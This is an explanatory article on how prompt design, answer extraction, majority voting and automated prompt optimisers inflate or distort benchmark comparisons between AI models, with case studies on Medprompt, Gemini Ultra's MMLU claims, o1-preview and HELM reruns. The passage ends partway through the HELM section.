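# Optimised Prompts and Inflated Baselines in Comparisons of AI Models

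## How a prompt becomes part of a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. MMLU, for instance, contains multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in a text and writes a continuation, so researchers put each question in a text called the prompt. The prompt can also include instructions, solved examples and formatting rules, and the same model can score very differently on the same questions with different prompts.

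The prompt's effect matters most when people compare scores. A comparison usually sets a new model, a system or a group of humans against a baseline, which is the score of an existing model. If a developer spent weeks on the prompt for one side and used a stock prompt for the other, the gap between the scores reflects differences in both ability and effort. Researchers call that effort elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, examples, tools, repeated attempts or larger budgets.

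### From question to score

The evaluator puts a question into the prompt, and the model writes some text. A small program then picks the answer out of that text (this step is extraction), compares it with the answer key and gives it a 1 or a 0. The score is the average over all questions. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, write this as a formula, and with the extraction step spelled out it reads:

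S(M, P) = (1/n) × Σ J(yᵢ, answer extracted from M(P(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n questions, P(xᵢ) is the prompt with that question in it, M(P(xᵢ)) is model M's output, yᵢ is the correct answer, and J is 1 if the output matches the answer and 0 otherwise. P covers the prompt's wording and everything else the evaluator sets around the model, including the length limit and the extraction rule.

Those seemingly minor settings can affect a score more than anything else does. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. With a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) per response, the model got 0.08% right. With a limit of 1,024, it got 93.18%, because it had room to reach an answer. Verma also scored a single set of responses several times, changing only the extraction rule. Taking the last number in each response gave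 90.37%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

Extraction also works better for some models than for others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the first extraction rule in *ABCD* (2026) found the answer in over 95% of outputs for most models, but in only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. Fallback rules found many of the rest. An evaluator who used only the first rule would have mistaken a difference in formatting for a lack of knowledge.

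Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of prompt sensitivity is this kind of scoring problem. They gave seven models the same questions under twelve reworded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.005 when a second language model judged the written answers. This is good evidence about rewordings but weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the templates varied wording and format and nobody had searched for the one that suited each model. Even across these rewordings, human graders found that all twelve templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of the sampled questions.

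P0 is a single prompt and setup that the evaluator applies to every model in the comparison, and S(M, P0) is model M's standard-prompt score. P\* is the best prompt or setup that somebody found by tuning for model M, so it differs from model to model. S(M, P\*) is the high-elicitation score, and the elicitation gain is S(M, P\*) − S(M, P0).

### One question, three prompts

Suppose a benchmark contains a question about a pump. The barest prompt contains the question and no solved examples, which makes it a zero-shot prompt:

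```
Answer with the letter only.

A pump moves 18 litres in 4 minutes. How much does it move in 10 minutes?
(A) 40 litres  (B) 45 litres  (C) 72 litres  (D) 180 litres
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts several solved questions first. They show the model the format and the kind of problem:

```
Five pencils cost 60 cents. What do eight pencils cost?
(A) 68 cents  (B) 80 cents  (C) 96 cents  (D) 480 cents
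Answer: C

A car burns 6 litres per 100 km. How much does it burn over 250 km?
(A) 12 litres  (B) 15 litres  (C) 18 litres  (D) 25 litres
Answer: B

A pump moves 18 litres in 4 minutes. How much does it move in 10 minutes?
(A) 40 litres  (B) 45 litres  (C) 72 litres  (D) 180 litres
Answer:
```

The third version asks for a chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

```
A pump moves 18 litres in 4 minutes. How much does it move in 10 minutes?
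(A) 40 litres  (B) 45 litres  (C) 72 litres  (D) 180 litres
Think step by step. Then finish with "the answer is (X)".
```

Under the first two prompts, the model has to give the letter immediately. Under the third, it can first write that the pump moves 4.5 litres a minute, so it moves 45 litres in ten minutes, so the answer is (B). The fixed closing phrase helps the extraction program find the answer. The template in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) includes a similar phrase, and when a model doesn't use it, a second model reads the response and looks for the answer.

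Chain of thought began as a few-shot technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written reasoning to the solved examples in the prompt. Eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to achieve the best GSM8K result at the time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that researchers later found the instruction "Let's think step by step" also elicits reasoning, without any solved examples. Chain of thought can therefore be used with either zero-shot or few-shot prompting.

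The order of the examples in a few-shot prompt can also change the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The order used in the source gave the lowest score, so an evaluator who never thought about order would have reported 35.8%. This result covers one small model and five orders, so the size of the spread shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models, and some of it may come from extraction problems of the kind Hua and colleagues describe.

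### Asking several times and taking a vote

Language models usually pick each next word with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the evaluator samples N responses to one question, extracts an answer from each and submits the most frequent. If five responses to the pump question end in B, B, D, B and A, the submitted answer is B. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the idea is that many lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers.

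Voting can lower accuracy when a model's wrong answers tend to be the same. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time on each independent try is right about 68% of the time when it takes a majority vote over five tries. If it is right only 40% of the time on each try, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the researchers sampled 40 responses per question and compared the majority vote with a single response. Voting raised arithmetic accuracy on all four models they tried. The prompt's wording was the same in both conditions, but they count as different values of P in S(M, P) because the model wrote 40 responses per question in one condition and only one in the other.

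### Programs that search for prompts

People often tune prompts by hand. A prompt optimiser is a program that automates this trial and error by testing many instructions and examples on sample questions and returning the prompt with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), eight models started with the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move in a chess puzzle. Six optimisers then tried to improve it using 559 training puzzles, and the final scores came from a separate 559 puzzles.

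An optimiser uses training questions to build candidate prompts and validation questions to choose among them. Its best score is biased upward because the winning prompt was chosen for scoring well on those validation questions. Only a held-out test set, which plays no part in choosing the prompt, gives a fair final score. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) kept the test set separate in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, when they re-ran benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public evaluation framework, with optimised prompts.

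Many optimisers are part of DSPy, a programming framework that Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues introduced in *DSPy* (2023). Its basic building block is bootstrapping, which produces few-shot examples from the model's own correct answers. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* gives the steps:

1. Take a training question and remove it from any examples already in the prompt, so that the model can't copy its answer.
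2. Run the model on the question and score the result.
3. If the result passes, keep the whole record (question, reasoning and answer) as a candidate example. If it fails, drop it.
4. Go on through the training questions, then put some of the kept records into the prompt.

This approach is appealing because the training data need only contain questions and final answers. The model generates the reasoning in its own style. A lucky guess with bad reasoning also passes, at least when the scorer checks only the answer.

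**BFRS** (bootstrap few-shot with random search) repeats this process, shuffling the training questions and varying the number of bootstrapped examples to get a different set each time. DSPy builds 16 candidate prompts by default, including one with no examples. All of them keep the original instructions. The optimiser scores every candidate on the validation questions and keeps the one with the highest score.

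**MIPROv2** searches over instructions and examples together. It descends from MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It first bootstraps several sets of examples. Then a language model reads a summary of the data, the program and some sample runs, and drafts candidate instructions. Ten instructions and ten example sets make 100 combinations, or 10,000 if the system has two prompts to fill, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. MIPROv2 instead tries one combination on a small batch of questions, updates a statistical model of which choices tend to score well, and uses that model to pick the next combination, a method called Bayesian optimisation. It periodically runs the leading candidates on the full set, and at the end it returns the best of those. One weakness, which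 Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out for this kind of search, is that it only chooses among instructions already drafted and doesn't use what it learns from the scores to write better ones.

**GEPA** (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a prompt's instructions in a loop, starting from a simple prompt and a small batch of training questions. The scorer returns a number and a written comment for each response, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements. A second language model uses the prompt, the responses and the comments to diagnose the errors and write a new instruction. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the validation questions and adds it to a pool. The next round starts from a prompt in that pool, though not always the one with the best average. GEPA picks at random from the prompts that do best on at least one validation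 question, excluding any that another prompt makes redundant, and favours those that lead on more questions. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

These methods need different amounts and kinds of data. DSPy's developers suggest plain bootstrapping for around ten examples, random search for 50 or more, and MIPROv2 for 200 or more. The larger sample for MIPROv2 is meant to prevent overfitting, where the prompt fits the quirks of the sample rather than the task. BFRS and MIPROv2 need only a numerical score for each response. GEPA can also run on scores alone, but according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the rewriting model then receives no information about why each attempt got its score. A simple run can cost about two dollars. According to DSPy's *Optimizers*, GEPA and MIPROv2 can cost up to hundreds of dollars.

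### What the two scores can tell, and why "upper bound" is a loose name

Agrawal and colleagues tested two models on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. They ran each model first with short starting prompts and then with prompts that GEPA had tuned for that model. Accuracy is in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

| Model | S(M, P0) | S(M, P\*) | Elicitation gain |
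|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.33 | 62.33 | 20.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.00 | 69.00 | 31.00 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B leads GPT-4.1 Mini by about four points with the starting prompts, but GPT-4.1 Mini leads by almost seven after tuning. These results are consistent because they compare the models using different prompts.

The first column shows how the models compare under the same conditions. Sadjoli and colleagues call this model-centric evaluation, and it suits someone who wants a model that copes with whatever prompt it is given. The conditions are not quite neutral, though, because the same prompt may suit some models better than others. The second column shows how well each model can do once someone has tuned its prompt, which is what matters to a company that will tune its prompts anyway. A comparison that takes one model's score from one column and its rival's from the other shows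 neither of these things.

People often call S(M, P\*) the model's "upper bound", and Sadjoli and colleagues speak of its "maximum possible performance". Taken literally this is backwards. P\* is the best prompt that somebody tried. The best prompt that exists must do at least as well on the same questions, because P\* is one of the candidates. So the high-elicitation score is a lower bound on what prompting can get out of the model. (There has to be some limit on what a prompt may contain, or the true maximum would belong to a prompt that lists the answers.)

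An optimiser cannot find the best prompt by testing them all. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call the full problem intractable because a prompt can be any string of text, the score doesn't show which part of the prompt produced it, and sample questions and budgets are small. The result therefore depends on how the optimiser searches. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, changing only the rule for picking which prompt to revise next. Always revising the current best prompt gained 6.05 points on average over the starting prompts, while GEPA's own rule gained 12.44. The first search had got stuck on an early success. Someone who ran only that search could have reported a figure more than six points too low as the model's upper bound.

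An optimised prompt can score lower than the one it started from. In the same paper, MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, from 27.33% to 20.00%. A search with several methods can also miss a higher-scoring prompt. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 71.1% with the best of the five prompting methods that Aali and colleagues compared, and 73.2% with GEPA, which they added as a check. The difference is within the margin of error of nearly three points, so it doesn't show that GEPA is the better optimiser, but it does show how easily trying one more method can change the best recorded score. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search the space of prompts exhaustively.

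## GPT-4 with Medprompt against Med-PaLM 2 and Gemini Ultra

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for the rest of that year it was the baseline other developers wanted to beat. Two Google models beat its published scores, Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions and Gemini Ultra on MMLU. Both times, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, responded by reporting a higher score for GPT-4 with a more elaborate prompt. Google and Microsoft together published enough figures for readers to work out how much of each lead came from the prompt.

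### A medical specialist against a general model

MedQA contains 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's first medical model, Med-PaLM, scored 67.2% on it. Mahdavi (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, reported up to 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2. Google started from a better general model, trained it further on medical data and added a prompting method called ensemble refinement, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning, then reads them and writes a refined answer.

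GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with five solved examples. The Microsoft researchers who ran that test deliberately kept the prompt simple to show how the model performed without elaborate prompting. Med-PaLM 2 answered many questions through a two-stage scheme of 44 model calls, with worked examples written by experts. The five-point gap therefore came from comparing different prompting methods as well as different models, and the difference in prompting favoured Med-PaLM 2.

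Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, put comparable work into GPT-4's side. Their method, Medprompt, goes like this:

1. Take each training question and turn it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a small separate model. Questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. Have GPT-4 write its reasoning and an answer for each training question. Store the question and the reasoning if the answer is right, and discard both if it is wrong.
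3. For each test question, find the five stored questions with the closest embeddings. The distance between embeddings u and v is 1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 0 when they point in the same direction.
4. Put those five questions, with GPT-4's reasoning, in front of the test question. Shuffle the test question's answer options and run GPT-4.
5. Do this five times with a new shuffle each time, and submit the option with the most votes.

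Step 2 uses the same filter as DSPy's bootstrapping, so it also lets lucky guesses through. The shuffling in step 4 deals with position bias, a model's tendency to favour an option such as A regardless of its content. If GPT-4 tends to pick A, five shuffles put different options in that position, so the resulting votes are spread across several answers instead of all going to one wrong answer.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* (2023), the post that announced the method, shows how accuracy on MedQA rose as the researchers added each part:

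| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 | |
| Random solved examples | 83.9 | 2.2 |
| The same, with reasoning written by GPT-4 | 87.3 | 3.4 |
| Examples chosen by similarity | 88.4 | 1.1 |
| Vote over shuffled options | 90.2 | 1.8 |

The last two gains, from similarity search and voting, are slightly uncertain. In the paper, Nori and colleagues credit voting with 2.2 points, which doesn't fit the 88.4% in the post. PromptHub, a company that makes prompting tools, reads the paper's chart as 0.8 points for similarity search and 2.1 for voting. On any of these readings, similarity search added the least, though it takes the most engineering.

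The gains also depend on the order in which the parts were added. Voting might have produced a larger or smaller gain if added directly to the bare prompt. Shapley values would be a fairer measure because they average each part's gain over every possible order, but they need far more runs, and Nori and colleagues left them for later. They ask readers to treat the individual numbers as approximations.

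With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when the examples contained the expert-written reasoning from Med-PaLM 2's prompt, and 86.9% when they contained reasoning GPT-4 had written itself. Nori and colleagues suggest that the model's own explanations, which were longer and more detailed, may suit its strengths and weaknesses better. If so, testing GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2's prompt for the sake of fairness would have underrated it by about three points.

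### What the Medprompt result settled

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA against Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. It answered about 47 more questions correctly, a difference too large to attribute to chance, and made 27% fewer errors. It also matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on the other eight datasets in the MultiMedQA medical collection. But both scored 95.2% on the professional medicine part of MMLU, and on PubMedQA, which has 500 questions, GPT-4 scored 82.0% and Med-PaLM 2 81.8%, a difference of one question.

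This was a better comparison than the earlier one because both models now had a carefully built prompt. If anything, more effort had gone into Med-PaLM 2's scores. Google had trained it on parts of these datasets and, for each dataset, published the best score from several prompting methods. GPT-4 used one method throughout, with five calls per question. The result is good evidence that a general model could match a specialist without medical training. It doesn't show that medical training is useless, because nobody had run Med-PaLM 2 with Medprompt or given GPT-4 the medical training.

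To check for overfitting, the researchers held out a random 20% of each dataset until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the prompt had not been overfitted to the questions used to develop it. Medprompt also beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points on eight datasets outside the original collection, including law, accounting and nursing exams, about the same as its 7.1-point gain on the medical sets. These results can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training. An earlier test had found no sign of memorisation, but such tests can miss it.

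Part of the nine-point gain that Nori and colleagues attribute to prompting, from 81.4% to 90.2%, probably comes from a better model (or luckier examples). The 81.4% is from the original release of GPT-4, and the 90.2% is from GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023. In the table above, random examples already give 83.9%, 2.5 points more than the older figure for what should be much the same prompt.

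A stronger baseline was available from the start. Microsoft's chart includes a score of 86.1% for "GPT-4 base", the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. Against that score, Med-PaLM 2's original lead would have been 0.4 points instead of 5.1.

### Gemini Ultra's 90.04%

Google announced Gemini in December 2023, a few days after the Medprompt paper appeared. The headline result was a score of 90.04% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, the largest version, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, the previous record holder. Ultra was also the first model to pass 89.8%, the benchmark authors' estimate of human expert performance.

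The two models were tested differently. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, using a prompt with five solved examples. For Ultra's score, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question, a setup it labels CoT@32. The label is easy to misread, and Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, a critical newsletter post from the following week, took it to mean 32 solved examples in the prompt.

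Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report, contains the scores needed to fill in both rows. It confirms the 83.7% for Ultra with five examples.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4, by 2.7 |
| 32 chains of thought, with routing | 90.04 | 87.29 | Ultra, by 2.75 |

GPT-4 leads in one row and Ultra in the other. The headline comparison used Ultra's higher score and GPT-4's lower one, which gives Ultra a lead of 3.64 points. Someone who wanted to promote GPT-4 could have done the opposite, comparing its 87.29% with Ultra's 83.7%, and announced a lead of 3.59 points. The choice matters this much because the method that uses more compute added 6.3 points to Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's.

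The claim that Ultra outperforms human experts also depends on the method. Ultra scores six points below the experts with five examples and a quarter of a point above them with 32 chains.

### How uncertainty-routed voting works

CoT@32 in Google's table is what Google calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought, which adds a rule to majority voting for questions on which the chains disagree. The model writes 32 chains of thought per question. If the share that agree on one answer is above a threshold, the evaluator uses that answer. Otherwise, the evaluator ignores all 32 and uses the greedy answer, which is the model's most likely answer when it responds without reasoning.

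With a threshold of 60%, if 24 of the 32 chains end in B, the model submits B. If 13 end in B, 11 in C and 8 in D, no option reaches 60%, so the model submits its direct answer, even if that is A, which no chain chose. Google reasoned that when a model's chains are this inconsistent, step-by-step reasoning may do more harm than good.

Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions. A threshold of zero would turn the method back into plain voting, and an unreachable one would turn it into direct answering. A tuned threshold therefore can't do worse than either of them on the validation questions, and it usually won't do much worse on the test. How much it gains depends on the model. In the report's appendix, Google separates the effects:

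| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain vote over 32 chains | 85.0 | about 87.3 |
| Vote with uncertainty routing | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra scored almost the same with direct answers, and GPT-4 led by more than two points with plain voting. Gemini Ultra led only with routing, which added five points to its score and almost nothing to GPT-4's.

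Routing's five-point gain over plain voting is large for a rule that applies only to disputed questions. The gain equals f × (g − v), where f is the share of disputed questions, and g and v are the accuracies of the direct answer and the majority answer on them. If a fifth of the questions were disputed, Ultra's direct answers to them would have to be 25 percentage points more accurate than its majority answers. So there must have been many questions that Ultra got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned. There were apparently few such questions for GPT-4.

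This weakens the second row of the two-by-two table as a test of the models. That row is much fairer than the headline comparison, because it uses the same procedure for both models and Google tuned the threshold for both. But Google proposed the procedure in a report on Gemini, and it happened to help Gemini far more than GPT-4. Google had no reason to look for a procedure that would help GPT-4 as much.

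### What Google disclosed

Google disclosed all of this. In the chart on its Gemini web page, at least in a later version that also introduces Gemini 1.5, Google labels GPT-4's score "5-shot" and adds in a footnote that "evaluations of previous SOTA [state-of-the-art] models use different prompting techniques". The version of Google's *Gemini* report archived on 11 December 2023, within days of the announcement, already included all four scores. Google had also paid to run GPT-4 with Google's own method through OpenAI's public interface, instead of just quoting OpenAI's number.

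The Decoder, a news site, pointed out at launch that Ultra beat GPT-4 with only one of the two prompting methods. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*, when critics attacked the mixed comparison, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean referred them to the technical report, where Ultra still leads when both models use CoT@32. Dean was right about that row of the table, but it doesn't answer the objection, because GPT-4 leads in the row above it.

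The methods also differed on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, as they had on MMLU. In the report's introduction, Google gives Ultra 62.4% on MMMU and says this beats the previous best model by more than five points. That score is a majority vote over 32 answers, while the 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, comes from one answer per question. With one answer each, Ultra scored 59.4%, so its lead was 2.6 points. Google was more careful on the web page, which uses the 59.4%.

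### Microsoft's reply with Medprompt+

Microsoft responded on 12 December, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft proves that GPT-4 can beat Google Gemini Ultra* (2023). Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes running GPT-4 with Medprompt on all of MMLU, and says the project took "just a couple of days". Medprompt as published scored 89.1%. Raising the number of votes from five to 20 increased the score to 89.56%. A new version, Medprompt+, reached 90.10%, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra.

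The new part dealt with much the same weakness as Google's routing. The researchers had noticed that GPT-4 did relatively poorly on certain MMLU topics, and suspected that long reasoning got in the way on simple factual questions. According to *promptbase*, the code collection that Microsoft released with the post, GPT-4 answers each question with the usual chains of thought and also with ten short few-shot prompts that ask for the answer directly. A separate call gives GPT-4 the question and asks, "Does answering the question above require a scratch-pad?" The chain-of-thought votes count double if GPT-4 answers yes and half if it answers no.

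With 20 chains and ten direct answers, and votes otherwise equal, a yes from the model gives the chains 40 votes to the direct answers' ten, and a no gives each side ten. The real calculation also used GPT-4's confidence in each answer, which OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide, so outsiders could not have repeated the run at the time. Both companies mixed reasoned and direct answers, but Google's rule depends on whether the chains agree, while Microsoft's depends on the model's response when asked about the question.

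GPT-4's lead of 0.06 points over Ultra amounts to about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. Even if the models had split, one right and one wrong, on only one question in 20, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.05/14,000), or 0.19 points. The lead is a third of that, so a fresh set of questions could easily have put Ultra in front. Changes to the prompting also had much larger effects than this lead. Going from five votes to 20 added 0.46 points, and Medprompt+ added another 0.54, without which Ultra would have kept the record.

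The half-point gain could also come from a little overfitting. The researchers designed Medprompt+ after seeing which MMLU topics GPT-4 did badly on, and neither the post nor the code's documentation mentions a held-out set like the one in the Medprompt paper.

The reply does show that GPT-4 could score 90% on MMLU. Google's attempt to get a high score from GPT-4 had yielded 87.29%, and Microsoft raised that by 2.8 points within days. Treating Google's figure as GPT-4's upper bound would have been an error about as large as Ultra's entire lead in that row.

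Microsoft's reply could not show that GPT-4 was the better model, because Ultra was not yet publicly released and Microsoft could not run it with Medprompt+. This was the main complaint in a post on Interconnects, which called such numbers marketing rather than science. The criticism is fair for Microsoft's 0.06-point lead, but less fair for Google. The post says Google could not test its competitor either, although Google had run GPT-4 itself.

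### The same reversal on five other benchmarks

Microsoft also published new GPT-4 scores on other benchmarks from Google's list. These got much less attention than the MMLU score, though they are in some ways more striking. The first column of the table below shows the GPT-4 scores Google used, either from its own runs or from earlier publications, and the second shows Microsoft's.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, as Google reported it | GPT-4, as Microsoft ran it | Gemini Ultra |
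|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.0 | 95.27 | 94.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 52.9 | 68.42 | 53.2 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 83.1 | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 83.7 | 82.4 |

On all five benchmarks, Ultra beats GPT-4 in the first column and loses to it in the second. Microsoft got its GPT-4 scores on all five without Medprompt. Its MATH and HumanEval scores came from zero-shot prompts, yet they are 15 and 21 points above Google's figures for GPT-4.

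Prompt wording alone probably doesn't explain gaps that large. Microsoft's MMLU chart labels the model GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version, while Google used previously published figures for HumanEval and DROP. OpenAI had probably improved the model in between. If so, Google's baseline was outdated as well as lightly prompted, and readers of its table could not have separated the two problems. Microsoft's table also mismatches methods, comparing zero-shot GPT-4 scores with Ultra scores obtained using four examples on MATH and a vote over 32 answers on GSM8K.

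The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* concluded that most of the differences between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were too small to matter in practice and that the two models were about equal. The published MMLU scores don't support a stronger conclusion than that.

### o1-preview and the end of the five-example prompt

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to reason at length before answering. Such a model does some of what Medprompt made GPT-4 do, without needing the prompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of Medprompt was still useful.

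The headline result for o1-preview was 96.0% on MedQA, against 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. The 96.0% appears to include voting, one of the main parts of Medprompt, although the paper's table labels it "0 shot" and the text presents it as the product of simple prompting. In Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a post about the same experiments, o1-preview has a baseline of 94.9% on MedQA, and a vote over 15 runs adds 1.1 points, which makes exactly 96.0%. Without voting, o1-preview still scores well above GPT-4 with Medprompt, but its lead is 4.7 points rather than 5.8.

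The post also gives the effect of each technique on six medical benchmarks. The first column of numbers is accuracy in per cent with a minimal zero-shot prompt, and the other columns are changes from that accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Five random examples | Five similar examples | Vote over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9 | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 81.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
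| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| US licensing exam, sample | 94.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 95.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |

Voting helped in every case. Solved examples mostly had no effect or reduced performance, and on MedQA the largest reduction came from examples similar to the question, the kind Medprompt is designed to select. Nori and colleagues suggest that including several similar examples in the prompt may have confused the model.

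Most of the changes are small, though. The Japanese exam has 275 questions, so its 1.2-point gain is about three questions. The loss on MedQA is stronger evidence, at 18 questions for random examples and 28 for similar ones, averaged over three runs. The prompt template shows only questions and answers, so the test did not cover examples with reasoning, which had helped GPT-4 most. The results suggest that examples without reasoning no longer reliably improved scores, but they don't establish that such examples hurt reasoning models.

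The wording of the prompt still made a difference. A detailed description of the task raised the average from 94.2% to 94.7%. Telling o1-preview to take its time rather than answer as fast as possible made it reason for longer and raised its MedQA score from 94.3% to 95.1%. Higher accuracy was also much more expensive. Running all of MedQA cost about $5 for 88% (GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, with few-shot examples), $50 for 92% (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and $500 for 96% (o1-preview with five votes).

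Five random examples raised GPT-4's MedQA score by 2.2 points and lowered o1-preview's by 1.4. For comparisons between models, this difference in direction matters more than the size of the changes. o1-preview leads by 13.2 points when both models get zero-shot prompts, and by 9.6 when both get five examples. Both comparisons use a shared standard prompt, but the leads differ by 3.6 points, as much as Google's headline lead for Gemini Ultra.

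*Absurd World* (2026), a later test of reasoning in scenarios with deliberately absurd rules, supports part of this finding and narrows it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score without examples to between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. But the harm was not specific to models trained to reason. Ordinary models also got worse, some of them far more, with Claude 3.5 Haiku dropping from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

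Reasoning models do benefit from examples on other tasks. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested two Gemini 2.0 models, one of them with built-in reasoning, on algebra problems unlike those in the examples. Both generally improved with carefully selected examples. The gains levelled off at around ten examples, and accuracy usually fell beyond 50.

How much examples help a model may depend more on how well it does without them than on whether it reasons. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples added 25 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for an early GPT-4o, while scores barely changed for most of the models that did well without them. That would fit o1-preview, which had little room to improve on most of the medical exams.

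The effect of examples also depends heavily on the task. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared 12 models and found that examples added an average of 23.9 points on news texts but only 3.4 on legal texts. Only Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, did worse with examples on both.

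## Standard benchmarks run again with optimised prompts

Companies with a stake in the result ran the Med-PaLM 2 and Gemini comparisons, each of which involved two models. In two later studies, researchers optimised the prompt for each of five or six models, and the ranking changed in both. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, though, and in the study built on Stanford's HELM framework, most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason before answering.

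### Six models on seven HELM benchmarks

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) to run many models on the same benchmarks with the same prompts. Its designers kept those prompts plain to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations".

Aali and colleagues connected DSPy to HELM and tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3 4B, and o3 Mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Three of the seven benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), are general. The other four are medical, including MedCalc-Bench, in which the model calculates values such as risk scores from patient notes.

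Each model answered the questions under five prompting methods. The last column gives the average number of tokens each method adds to HELM's prompt.

| Method | What the prompt contains | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | A fixed instruction, no examples, no chain of thought | 0 |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in DSPy's template, which names the input and output fields | 138 |
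| Zero-Shot CoT | The same, plus a field for reasoning before the answer | 164 |
| BFRS | The same, plus solved examples chosen by random search | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | Solved examples and a rewritten instruction | 1,816 |

The rewritten instructions can be theatrical. MIPROv2's prompt for medical calculations tells the model it is in a busy emergency room and adds, "The patient's life may depend on your accuracy."

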